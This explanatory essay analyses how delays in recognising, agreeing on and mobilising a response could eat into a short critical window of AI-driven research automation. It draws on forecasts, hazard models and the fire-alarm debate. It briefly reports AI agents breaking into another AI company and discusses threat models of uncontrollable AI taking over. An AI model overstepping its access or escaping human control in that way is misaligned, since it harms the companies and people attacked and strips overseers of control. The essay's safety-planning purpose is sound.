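# Recognition and mobilization delays in a short AI safety window

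## The critical period and the delay before anyone acts

Some researchers who plan for the dangers of advanced AI expect a short critical period to begin once AI research is fully or almost fully automated, meaning that AI systems design, run and judge it. AI systems would then be good enough to speed up protective work, such as research on keeping AI under human control or defenses against engineered diseases, and people could still control them, which might not be true later. Common guesses for the length of this period range from 6 to 18 months.

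Part of the critical period will pass before the response begins. Somebody has to notice that the period has started, companies and governments have to decide on a response, and then staff, computing power and money have to be moved. If this delay stays about the same however short the period is, it takes up a larger share of a shorter period. This is why there is interest in triggers, which are observable conditions that people choose in advance and tie to a particular response.

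### Why automation might compress years into months

AI improves when developers use more computing power or find better software, which includes model design, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on software because improving it doesn't require new chip factories. Once AI can replace human researchers, a company can run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They find better software, which creates a feedback loop by making the next automated researchers more capable and letting the same chips run more of them.

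Diminishing returns work against this acceleration, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. It estimates that language models double in efficiency roughly every six months and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the effort grew. If so, progress would keep accelerating after AI research is automated, and dramatically better systems could follow within months on the same hardware. Experiments would still need computing power, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to ease both constraints, which is plausible but extrapolates from research that humans did.

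A simple ratio shows how much depends on that balance. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Let b be the time one doubling of uplift takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

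T × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) months.

In the group's older model, b was about 0.7. In the newer model's median case it is 1.2, counting only improvements in the AI's judgment about which experiments to run. If T is three months, ten doublings take just under 10 months when b is 0.7 and about six and a half years when it is 1.2. Growth in computing power, which the full model includes, would shorten both times. In 38 percent of the group's simulations b was below 1, and in 17 percent it was below 0.7. So the same group, modeling the same mechanism, gets a critical period of months or of many years depending on b, which nobody has yet been able to observe directly.

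### Crunch time and its length

Ajeya Cotra, a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls the critical period "crunch time". In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she says it begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading AI company, or perhaps at all of them. The systems might not be very dangerous yet, but progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might now take a year or two, or even six months. Crunch time ends with superintelligence that people cannot control and that could easily take over the world. During this period, Cotra wants society to move as much AI labor as it can from improving AI to protective work: safety research, patching software vulnerabilities, biodefense and improving collective decisions.

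In her judgment, the window would last 12 months if nobody slowed down. This roughly follows from the compression she describes, since a decade of progress at ten times the speed takes a year. She does not think 12 months is enough, and given a clear early warning, she would vote to stretch the transition to ten years or more. This makes it harder to treat the window as fixed, because one of the main things a response could do is lengthen it.

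Her plan works only if there is a period when AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. People have to be able to notice this period as it approaches, and it has to last at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. The plan can also fail in a longer period if the first automated researchers are very good at AI research but poor at everything else.

The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It is the time, at full speed, from an "Automated Coder", which does all of a company's coding, to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls itself "highly uncertain" about speed and offers the number "for the sake of example", to show how a risk limit might work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause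 AI, adopts the same 18 months as a scenario input, so it adds no independent support for the figure.

The 12 and 18 months also measure different periods. Coding is one part of research, so an Automated Coder should arrive before the full automation of research that starts Cotra's period, which ends at vastly superhuman AI. Neither period ends exactly when protective action stops working. People use capability milestones as stand-ins for that moment because they can define the milestones.

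The forecasts behind these round figures span wide ranges. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 60 percent chance that it follows within three. The remaining 40 percent covers slower outcomes, including runs in which the acceleration stalls until more computing power arrives. Gan reports that the group's published forecasts for the shorter stretch to Top-Expert-Dominating AI have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

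Other people reject the whole range. Cotra describes one camp, which she associates with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that expects a rather sudden jump to extreme superintelligence. If the change took days or weeks, she says, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Mainstream economists, as she describes them, expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25, in which case there may be no critical period. A window of 6 to 18 months falls between these positions and is a serious possibility, but it shouldn't be treated as settled.

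In late 2026 AI has not reached the Automated Coder milestone, though it does a growing share of the coding. In Anthropic's surveys, its employees estimated that AI speeds up their coding about four times, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, but they probably overestimate the effect. The evaluation organization METR has found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Early in the year the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to an earlier date. By August more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

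### The window and the three lags

The following terms keep the pieces apart.

- The window, W, is the time from the start of the critical period to the point after which protective action no longer works.
- The recognition lag is the time from the start of the window until the actors who matter accept that it has started.
- The agreement lag is the time from recognition until those actors have decided on a response.
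- The mobilization lag is the time from the decision until people, computing power, money and legal authority are at work.

The total lag, L, is the sum of the three lags. The lag share is L divided by W. Usable time is W minus L, or zero if L is longer than W.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, imagined running a philanthropic funder as signs of an intelligence explosion came in. He expected to dither for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false start, which is an example of agreement lag. Cotra added that grants at Open Philanthropy pass through two to four layers of approval, a process not designed for billion-dollar decisions. Mobilization lag follows the decision, because the funder still has to obtain computing power and access to the best models when everyone else wants them too.

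The three-part split is modeled on one from economics. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay in a government's reaction to a boom or slump into the time between the need for action and recognition of that need, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects. These lags match the ones for AI closely but not exactly. Friedman's first is the recognition lag, and his second covers both agreement and mobilization. His third is not part of L and falls within usable time. A safety project that needs four months to produce anything has to start at least four months before the window closes, so W minus L overstates what a late response can achieve.

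Friedman's reasons for the delays also apply to AI. In a passage reproduced by AIER, an American economics institute, he blames inertia and politics for lengthening the delay between recognizing a problem and acting on it, and he favors an automatic framework over discretionary policy. The Future of Freedom Foundation, describing the same three delays, notes that the economy keeps changing while officials collect data and deliberate, so the need for a policy may have changed by the time it takes effect. The equivalent in AI would be a safeguard that takes effect after the developer has already replaced the model it was meant for.

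Gan uses a similar inequality for a different emergency, in which a rival secretly breaks a pause. The paused country keeps its lead only if the time to detect the breach plus the time to implement a response is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. His window concerns rivalry between states and is little guide to the length of crunch time, but in both cases a response that would work in principle fails if it starts too late.

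The start of the window has to depend on a fact about AI systems, whether or not anyone knows it. If the window began when people noticed it, the recognition lag would be zero by definition. *Slowing AI*, a short post on the same subject, places crunch time shortly before developers deploy the critical models. Because this definition counts back from the end, nobody could date the start until those models were at hand.

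The share of the critical period lost to delay depends on when the period is said to start, even among starting points that don't depend on anyone noticing a change. In a hypothetical case, an Automated Coder arrives in month 0, AI takes over the rest of AI research in month 6, the main actors accept this in month 7, their response takes effect in month 9, and the window closes in month 18.

| Start of the window | W (months) | L (months) | Lag share | Usable time (months) |
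| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder, month 0 | 18 | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| Full research automation, month 6 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9 |
| Recognition itself, month 7 | 11 | 2 | 18% | 9 |

The rows describe the same events and differ only in when the critical period is said to start. Two people could agree about every event and still quote lag shares of 50 and 25 percent, so a lag share means little unless the start is stated with it. Usable time is the safer number to plan with because it runs from the response to the close of the period, and so is the same in every row.

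When the window closes also depends on the kind of protection. Cotra singles out stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as work with a long lead time. To be useful, measures like these may have to be started before the critical period begins.

### The argument in five premises

1. No clear alarm marks the start of the window, so recognition takes time.
2. Agreement and mobilization take more time after that.
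3. The total lag does not shrink in proportion to the window.
4. Lost time is costlier in a short window than in a long one.
5. Triggers set in advance can cut the lag at an acceptable cost, including the cost of false alarms, which are triggers that fire although the window has not begun.

If all five hold, triggers are worth more the shorter the window is.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that L is greater than zero. The link to short windows comes from premise 3. If people decided ten times faster whenever events moved ten times faster, the lag would take up the same share of every window. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives reason to doubt that they would, because faster technology does not speed up human thought and many institutions run on rigid schedules. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee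 meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. The paper also allows that AI advisors might help significantly, so premise 3 is not obvious.

Some people who take short windows seriously could object to premise 4. A lag uses up the first months of the window, and the AI Futures Project holds that the late months are the valuable ones, because the danger is greater then and the AI systems available for safety work are smarter. On that view, losing a month at the start does less harm than losing an average month. Cotra's plan suggests the opposite, because she wants each generation of AI to help secure the next, and a delay at the start would set back the later steps.

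Shortening the delay helps only if people start acting before the window closes. A trigger that cuts the delay from nine months to three gives them six more months to act in a one-year window, but no extra time in a two-week window unless it fires before the window opens.

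## How much of the window a fixed delay takes

Premise 4 is that lost time does more harm in a short window than in a long one. The lag share measures only how much of the window people lose. A four-month delay, for example, takes a ninth of a three-year window and all of a four-month one. The harm depends on what people would have done with that time, so the lag share alone doesn't establish the premise.

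### The arithmetic of a four-month lag

Suppose the total lag L is four months regardless of how long the window W is, and triggers would cut it to one month. Both numbers are illustrative, and whether L stays fixed in a short window is a separate question.

| Window W (months) | Lag share at L = 4 | Usable months at L = 4 | Usable months at L = 1 | Increase in usable time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
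| 36 | 11% | 32 | 35 | 9% |
| 18 | 22% | 14 | 17 | 21% |
| 12 | 33% | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| 6 | 67% | 2 | 5 | 150% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 3 | from nothing |

The gain is three months in every row. The last column rises faster than the lag share because it divides that gain by a shrinking usable time.

Suppose a team patches 100 critical software vulnerabilities a month. With the shorter lag, it patches 3,500 instead of 3,200 in a 36-month window, and 300 instead of none in a four-month window. The gain is 300 patches in both windows, though it looks far more impressive in the short one. If every patch prevents the same amount of harm, cutting the lag is worth the same in both windows, and premise 4 is false.

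The team with the short window is in worse shape, but that alone doesn't show that it needs the help more. Being worse off makes three extra months more valuable only if a month is worth more to a team that has few of them, and that has to be argued separately.

### What would make a short window different

Let V(U) be the value of U usable months. As long as the window is at least four months long, cutting the lag from four months to one is worth

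V(W − 1) − V(W − 4).

This difference grows as W shrinks if each additional usable month is worth less than the one before (diminishing returns). One example is V(U) = ln(1 + U), where the 1 makes the value zero when there is no usable time. With this function, the first usable month is worth 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10. The value of the shorter lag is ln(W / (W − 3)), which is 0.09 in a 36-month window and 1.39 in a four-month window, about sixteen times as much.

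Diminishing returns are plausible for protective work, because people who are short of time do the most valuable things first. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes a version of this in an economic model of AI development. In the model, a month of safety research at a company's usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, and the next month removes 8.3 percent of what is left, which is a smaller amount. At that rate, cutting the lag from four months to one would remove a further 7 percent of the original danger by the end of an 18-month window, and a further 19 percent by the end of a six-month one. The result supports premise 4 only as far as the assumption holds. Gan chose the form of the relationship and notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

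Returns could also increase. If the first months of work produce tools that speed up everything after them, the shorter lag is worth more in a long window, because the tools have more time to help. Cotra's plan, in which each generation of AI helps secure the next, partly fits this pattern. With V(U) = U², for example, the shorter lag is worth 201 in a 36-month window and 21 in a six-month one.

One could also defend premise 4 by assuming a job that produces nothing until it is finished. Suppose retraining a model to remove a dangerous tendency takes four months. The retraining then needs a window of at least eight months if the lag is four months, and at least five if the lag is one month. The shorter lag therefore turns failure into success only when the window is at least five months but less than eight.

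| Window W (months) | Gain if every month is worth the same | Gain with logarithmic value | A job that takes four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 3 | 0.09 | finishes with either lag |
| 12 | 3 | 0.29 | finishes with either lag |
| 6 | 3 | 0.69 | finishes only with the shorter lag |
| 4 | 3 | 1.39 | fails with either lag |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | fails with either lag |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | fails with either lag |

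The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. No column keeps rising as the window shrinks. With logarithmic value, the gain peaks when the window is exactly as long as the original lag, because the three extra months are then the first three. A shorter window leaves fewer than three months to gain. Once the window is no longer than the reduced lag, shortening the lag is worth nothing, because even the reduced lag uses up the whole window. So the claim that triggers are worth more in shorter windows is at best true down to the length of the original lag.

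A single job is a crude test, since there would be many jobs of different lengths. The shorter lag makes room for every job that takes more than W − 4 months but no more than W − 1. If most of the valuable jobs are short, more of them fall in that range when the window is short. This is a different source of diminishing returns, because a long window already has room for most of the valuable jobs.

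### When nobody knows how long the window is

Nobody will know the length of the window in advance, so a shorter lag can be judged by how much it raises the chance of finishing a job in time. Suppose the window is equally likely to last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and the job needs four usable months. A four-month lag leaves 0, 2, 8 or 20 usable months, which is enough in two of the four cases, or 50 percent. A one-month lag leaves 2, 5, 11 or 23 months, which is enough in three cases, or 75 percent.

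All of that improvement comes from the six-month window. The longer lag cuts the chance of finishing by a third, but a planner who used only the average of the four possible windows, 11.25 months, would miss this, because a four-month job fits into that average with either lag.

The result depends on how long the job takes. With the same four windows, the chance of finishing a two-month job rises from 75 to 100 percent, while a job of six to eight months gains nothing, because none of the four windows is of a length where the three months would make a difference. In general, the gain for a four-month job equals the probability that the window lasts at least five months but less than eight. Eli Lifland's forecast gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year, which would cap that gain at 30 percentage points. The gain would probably be well below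 the cap, since the 30 percent also includes windows under five months and windows of eight months or more.

### Months, capability and danger

All of this counts every month of the window equally, although far more happens in the last month than in the first if AI progress accelerates.

Gan models the 18-month takeoff from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, assuming that computing power doubles every six months and that AI at the end does research ten times as fast as AI at the start with the same computing power. Together, these assumptions make research 28 times as fast by the end. Capability, measured on an index from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the last, takes 15.1 months to reach one half and about three more to reach 1.

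Danger is even more concentrated, with three quarters of the total falling in the last three months. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already lost it. This rate rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

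A four-month lag at the start takes up 22 percent of this 18-month window. By Gan's formulas, about 6 percent of the rise in capability and less than 2 percent of the danger occur during that lag. A nine-month lag takes up half of the window, but only about 18 percent of the rise and 6 percent of the danger occur during it.

These inputs are assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In a companion paper, Gan lists among the assumed inputs that the danger is concentrated late in the window. The calibration can show what follows if the early months are safe, but citing it as evidence that they are safe would be circular.

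An early delay in this calibration exposes people to very little danger while it lasts, but it can deprive them of safety knowledge that would have protected them in the last three months of the window. Suppose a company responds by doubling the rate at which its safety research produces results, which takes nine times the computing power because of diminishing returns. If it does this at month 4 instead of month 1 and capability advances on the same schedule, the hazard at every later date is 29 percent higher.

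For the same reason, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recommends doing more of the extra safety work early if the computing power for it is taken from customer use. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, and knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger still ahead. The recommendation holds unless safety research quickly becomes more productive as AI improves.

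A pause is different because it adds time whenever it begins. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure so that a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research continuing and computing power held constant, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. By the same formulas, starting the pause at month 4 leaves the chance at about 42 percent, only two percentage points higher. Postponing the pause from month 10 to month 14 raises the chance by about 13 points, from 47 to 60 percent.

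After month 15.9, this kind of pause does more harm than good, because the model it would hold in place is already dangerous and little further danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, the turning point comes at month 16.7. The window for pausing therefore closes about one to two months before the final milestone, depending on what the company does with the pause.

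The AI Futures Project thinks late months are worth more, partly because smarter AI systems would be better at safety research. Gan tested this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff. The best time to begin a year-long pause was still the start. It moved to month 9.2 only when half of the early knowledge also became useless for later models. In that case, the chance of catastrophe was 27 percent with the later pause and 30 percent with an immediate one. Waiting is therefore reasonable in some versions of the model, but it gains little.

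Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favors late delay in many of the cases he considers, with a quick move to advanced capability and then a brief pause before full deployment. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait for safer AI, given that some of them will die of other causes in the meantime. He finds that an earlier launch is better when safety progress is very fast or very slow, because a long wait is then either unnecessary or useless. This suggests that a month saved by a trigger is most valuable when safety research makes steady but not rapid progress.

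The acceleration gives premise 4 some support of its own. If Gan's 18-month curve kept its shape but ran in six months, a four-month lag would cover the first two thirds of it. About 29 percent of the rise in capability and 11 percent of the danger would then occur during the lag, compared with 6 percent and less than 2 percent in the 18-month takeoff. A fixed lag reaches further into the steep part of a shorter takeoff, so cutting a month from it is worth more, even if every unit of protection has the same value. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which it might not in a faster takeoff.

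The pace of change also affects whether a response still fits the systems it was designed for. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, compare two times:

τ_capability < τ_response.

People need time to assess each important change to deployed AI systems and put an adequate response in place. When the typical interval between these changes is shorter than that time, the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last one.

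In Gan's calibration, the first tenth of the rise in capability takes about six months, the second tenth 3.6 months and the last tenth about ten days. If each tenth counts as an important change, a four-month response is fast enough only for the first. A response can become too slow long before the window closes, so the inequality is a different test from whether L is longer than W.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the inequality doesn't show that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or the developer may postpone deployment until the response is ready. The size of each change matters as well as its timing. A test written for one model might be out of date before anyone runs it, but a limit on what AI systems may access could keep working through several changes.

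The slow start also makes recognition harder. In Gan's calibration, a pause is cheapest if it begins in the first months, when capability has risen by only a few percent of its eventual total and there is the least to notice.

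## Why there may be no clear alarm

The case for premise 1, that no clear alarm marks the start of the window, comes largely from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was responding to people who planned to start working on AI safety once artificial general intelligence (AGI) was visibly close. AGI is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task people can. Yudkowsky thought the sign they were waiting for would never come. *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with about half of his essay and disputes the rest.

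### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky begins with real fire alarms, which usually ring when nothing is burning. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people hesitate over smoke and walk out when the alarm rings. He argues that people can leave without looking foolish because the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, knows that the others know this, and so on.

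He concludes that people often mistake a fear of looking foolish for doubt about the danger, and he offers a way to tell the two apart. Someone might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years and find this too uncertain to act on. If acting would feel easy once everyone else gave the same estimate and agreed on what people should do at 50 percent, then uncertainty wasn't the obstacle, because the probability is the same in both cases.

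The rest of the argument explains why AI won't supply such an alarm.

1. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later.
2. The leading project determines when the breakthrough comes, and people outside it know less than those inside.
3. Every advance short of AGI has a reassuring explanation. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought.
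4. Leading researchers have implied that they will believe AGI is close when they can see how to build it, or when their own work stops feeling difficult. Both would happen only near the very end.
5. So no event before AGI itself will create common knowledge that it is time to act, and anyone who waits for one will act too late or not at all.

The third step has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on Yudkowsky's essay, lists feats that people once expected to signal AGI, including winning at chess and Go, making art and driving cars. AI has since managed them without convincing most people that AGI was imminent. The explainer adds that some people saw some features of an alarm in ChatGPT's release, because it raised public awareness and attention to AI safety grew afterwards. An event can evidently serve as a partial alarm, a possibility the essay mostly passes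 over.

His conclusion also doesn't quite match premise 1. He makes an exception for AGI itself, and an AI system that had fully automated AI research would be close to AGI or might already be AGI. His argument therefore technically allows an alarm at the start of the window. His reasons still apply, though, because the first people to see the automation would work at the leading company, and everyone else could explain away what they heard.

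### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky bases his psychological argument on an experiment about how other people's presence affects the response to a possible danger. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had people fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent. They watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened, according to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College.

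| People in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
| --- | --- |
| One participant | 75% |
| One participant and two actors who showed no concern | 10% |
| Three participants | 38% (three of eight groups) |

With three participants, there are three chances that somebody speaks up. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, and had decided independently, the share of groups reporting it would have been

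1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 percent.

The observed 38 percent is what one would expect if each person had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting it, close to the 10 percent among people sitting with the actors. But eight groups are a small sample, and one more group reporting would have raised the figure to 50 percent.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Grace reports that Latane and Darley favored a similar explanation that doesn't depend on embarrassment, in which people don't see the smoke as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them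 answer honestly.

If people see the danger from AI but keep quiet, an event that makes concern respectable could lead them all to speak up at once. If they have persuaded themselves that nothing is wrong, they also need evidence that is hard to explain away.

Later research suggests that the presence of others does less to hold people back when the danger is plain. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that the bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. The presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) describes the pooled evidence more cautiously, saying the effect is weaker when people see a situation as dangerous. Security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded at least one bystander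 intervening in about nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* (2025) reports that bystanders in this kind of footage calmed things down more successfully when there were more of them and they coordinated.

People would argue over whether AI research was accelerating, so the start of the window would be more like the smoke than like a fight, which anyone nearby can see. The camera footage is encouraging about what groups do once they recognize an emergency, but it shows little about how long recognition takes.

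### Grace's reply

Grace doubts that the smoke experiment shows groups underreacting. Three people have more information between them than one, and if all three doubt that the smoke signals a fire, staying put may be reasonable. There was no fire, so the people who sat alone may have overreacted.

She also questions whether shame about fear is the cause. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see their response. Grace feels a similar reluctance about acts that have nothing to do with fear, such as wearing a cape in public or leaving a gap in an airport queue so that everyone can move less often, so perhaps people dislike standing out in general.

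She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how fire alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when a fire warden did. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. If people often ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that everybody else thinks it is time to leave.

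She thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake sleeping people and give cautious people a justification for leaving other than their own judgment. In schools and dormitories, they also have the backing of an institution that will discipline anyone who stays inside.

Grace then argues that people don't need an alarm before they act. Concern about the ozone layer, climate change and genetic engineering spread without a single event settling the matter. A few scientists worried about certain recombinant DNA experiments. Their concern spread and led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Concern about AI has also grown without such an event. In a survey that Grace helped run, the median machine learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent.

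She describes this as a gradual process. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second says yes, and a third gets up to look. Whoever speaks first risks the most embarrassment and makes it easier for the next person. Fear of judgment slows the group down but doesn't stop it from acting. She advises reading the evidence as it comes in and correcting for the bias toward calm. It would be a mistake to act early merely because no alarm will ring.

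The reply is a good argument against the idea that people will sit in the smoke until they die, but a much weaker one against premise 1, which requires only that recognition takes time. Grace's own example of the ozone layer shows how long this can take. The US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the ozone depletion hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible, but governments didn't agree on the Montreal Protocol until 1987. A process that succeeds over eleven years could still fail in a 12-month window. Grace says that the process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge", and she suspects that the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late. Her view of a short window is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than their disagreement about alarms suggests.

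Grace's most useful point for planning is that people build fire alarms. Someone chose how much smoke sets off the siren, and a dean wrote the evacuation rule long before any fire, when caution wasn't embarrassing. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early and persuading respected institutions to endorse both what they mean and what precautions should follow. This is very close to a trigger. Institutional backing doesn't make the alarm accurate, because an institution with the authority to order an evacuation may judge the danger no better than anyone else.

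### Evidence, warning shots and common knowledge

People use "alarm" to mean evidence that the window has opened, a warning shot, or common knowledge. Each of these can occur without the others. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows people what could happen on a larger scale.

A company's internal records might contain strong evidence that AI has taken over its research, even if no one has been harmed and no outsider knows. A warning shot can become famous without providing much evidence about the window. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack showed that AI systems could cause harm, but not how fast AI was improving AI.

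Warning shots may also come late. Gan's calibration assumes that most of the danger comes in the last three of its 18 months. If smaller accidents followed the same pattern, people who waited for one would probably lose most of the window. Real accidents might come earlier, but there is no guarantee that a survivable one would come before a catastrophic one.

Common knowledge matters most when acting alone puts the actor at a disadvantage. Suppose two rival companies each discover that AI is now doing nearly all of their research. Each would slow down if the other did, but neither will do so alone for fear of falling behind. Both have strong evidence about their own systems, yet neither knows what the other has seen, so both continue. Public statements from both would remove that uncertainty, although each would still have to trust the other to slow down.

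Common knowledge of a danger doesn't ensure agreement on how to respond. Grace notes that people who agree there is a problem may still disagree over whether to go and take a look or jump out of the window. She considers the bombing of Hiroshima a fairly natural moment for the whole world to start taking nuclear weapons seriously at the same time. Japan still hadn't surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, though Grace allows that surrendering may not be as simple as leaving a building. Common knowledge can therefore end the recognition lag before any of the agreement lag has passed. An effective fire drill shortens both lags because people learn beforehand what to do when the alarm rings.

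### A signal that is clear enough to act on

Ajeya Cotra doesn't expect benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, to provide a clear warning. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that scores on each benchmark rise steeply and then flatten near the maximum, after which researchers write a harder one and the pattern repeats. Even perfect scores on every benchmark in use at the time wouldn't have convinced her that an AI system could take over the world. People can therefore easily dismiss a high score as a sign that another test was too easy, much as they dismissed Deep Blue's victory.

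Cotra would trust observed productivity more. If a company's researchers are making discoveries faster than before, AI is speeding up research in practice, however it performs on tests. She calls this a "very late but also very clear signal", late because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can observe it. Earlier signs could come in time to act on, but they are easier to dispute, so people are less likely to believe them.

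The companies would see the signal first, and they have reasons to keep it to themselves. They invite rivals to copy them if they reveal unusually fast progress and disappoint their investors if they reveal slow progress. Cotra also worries that a leading company could keep its best systems for internal use, leaving the public to judge AI by weaker products. She wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, because this shows how far people have handed over control of the work.

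Cotra thinks sending all of this to a government agency and letting it decide when to sound the alarm would be better than nothing but worse than publishing it. An agency with 10 or even 50 people working on the question might struggle to interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly. It would also need enough confidence to announce a conclusion with very disruptive implications, and other people would have to listen.

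Cotra expects recognition to require a conversation across society, as it did with COVID. She also compares it to Joe Biden's poor performance in a 2024 presidential debate, which set off weeks of argument and ended with his leaving the race. She thinks a small group with formal authority would have found it very hard to bring about the same result. An open discussion also lets experts who have paid little attention join in. Cotra's example is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his skepticism about such scenarios. If he examined the data and said publicly that the danger was real, he could persuade people whom no agency would reach. Rumors at San Francisco parties can't convince officials in Washington, London or Brussels in the same way.

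The drawback is delay. Biden withdrew 24 days after a debate that tens of millions of people had watched live, and 24 days is 13 percent of a six-month window. An argument over technical data that few people understand would probably take longer. A small agency might reach a conclusion sooner, but the recognition lag ends only when the actors who matter accept that conclusion.

### Whether September 2026 was an alarm

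In September 2026 several prominent people came close to saying in public that the critical period was beginning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that AI was now building AI. A paper by 22 authors said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace, had not occurred but might be near. President Donald Trump rejected slowing down.

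Part of Yudkowsky's prediction held up poorly. He had expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against worrying about human extinction until almost the end, but Amodei used his position to call for pacing the technology. Voicing concern had clearly become less socially risky since 2017 through years of argument and growing evidence, much as Grace's account would suggest.

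The prediction about common knowledge fared better. The statements left room for dispute, since AI can write much of the code for its successors while people still choose the research and progress speeds up only moderately. A reader could believe both Amodei and the 22 authors and still not know whether the window had opened, because Cotra's definition requires full or almost full automation and Amodei described a process that was only starting.

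Many people inside the AI companies didn't need the alarm, since more than 1,000 employees had already signed the August letter on pacing AI development. September mainly made it easier for them to repeat in public what they already believed. Skeptics had less reason to change their minds, because Amodei and Hinton had warned about AI for years and Amodei also runs a company that benefits when people think its products are powerful. It would have been harder for them to dismiss a fellow skeptic, such as Narayanan, who had changed his mind.

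Trump's refusal has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. If he doubted that AI was close to automating its own development, the US government had not yet recognized the problem, and better evidence might have helped. If he believed it was close but thought slowing down would be worse, perhaps because a rival country would catch up, recognition was no longer the obstacle, and more evidence of acceleration might have made him even more eager to go faster.

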